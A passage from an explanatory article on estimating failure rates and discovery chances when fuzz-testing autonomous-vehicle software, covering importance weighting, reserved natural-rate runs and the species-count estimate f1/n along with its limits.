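or one failure in 100,000 drives. The 10,000 runs take 17 days on one simulator. Drawing scenarios at their natural rate would take about five million runs, or 24 years, to see 50 such failures.

The method is less useful for dangers that the tester didn't anticipate. In the example, the 5,000 drives without a pedestrian all passed, but by the rule of three their failure rate could be as high as 3/5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. Such drives make up 99.9 per cent of real traffic, so they alone could make the overall failure rate about 60 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. A single failure among them would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would raise the estimate to about 1 in 4,800.

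Importance weighting also requires the tester to know both probabilities. p(x) has to come from traffic data, and if pedestrians step out twice as often as they do in the data, the true rate of such failures is twice the estimate. The generator must also have some chance of producing every scenario in which the vehicle could fail, because no weight can correct for scenarios it cannot generate, such as those with cars faster than DriveFuzz's speed limit allows.

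For a guided fuzzer, q(x) is the harder of the two to find because it changes after every result, and many different chains of mutations can lead to the same scenario. A fuzzer could be designed to record the probability of each choice it makes, but one that only keeps the worst mutant doesn't record these probabilities. An easier solution is to reserve some runs for scenarios drawn at their natural rate and estimate the failure rate from those runs alone. If a tenth of 16,000 runs were reserved and none failed, the limit would be 3/1,600, or about 1 in 530.

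### The chance of discovering something new

Testers who can't estimate a failure rate can still ask whether a search is likely to find anything more. Böhme, one of the researchers behind AFLFast, has proposed an estimate that ecologists use when they count species. The tester sorts runs into kinds, such as program paths or types of failure, and counts how many kinds have appeared exactly once. If f₁ is that number and n is the number of runs, then

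chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

We can see why by setting aside one of the n runs and treating it as the next run. It would be a discovery only if no other run showed the same kind, so its kind must have appeared exactly once. This is true of f₁ of the n runs.

Suppose that 1,000 random scenarios reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of which appeared only once. The chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 4/1,000, so the tester can expect to find one after about 250 runs, or ten hours at 25 runs an hour. If the next discovery would probably take several months, the tester may decide to stop or to change the inputs.

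The estimate can also limit the remaining risk. If no run has failed so far and every failure would count as something new, the next run is no more likely to fail than to show something new. For an ordinary fuzzer that has made 10 million runs and seen 50 paths exactly once, the estimated chance of a new path on the next run is about five in a million, so the estimated chance of a failure is at most that.

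This argument depends on the next run coming from the same source as the earlier ones. AV-Fuzzer found no new type of violation after the first 20 of its 200 hours. If each type appeared at least twice, f₁ is zero, but only for scenarios with two other cars on the same stretches of road. Adding a third car would change the source. Guidance also changes it, because each new seed lets the fuzzer reach scenarios it couldn't reach before. The estimate can therefore be too low just before a fuzzer finds a seed that leads to many others.

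The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the road were divided into one-centimetre blocks, the estimate would stay close to 100 per cent however long the search lasted. Flaky tests also raise it. If simulator noise makes one run in 100 look unlike any other, it adds ten false discoveries to every 1,000 runs and raises the estimate by one percentage point. That increase is more than twice the true figure in the example above.

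Basing the estimate on code paths causes the opposite error in autonomous systems. Autoware's code coverage levelled off while failures kept appearing, so an estimate based on covered code would soon have put the chance of a discovery close to zero.
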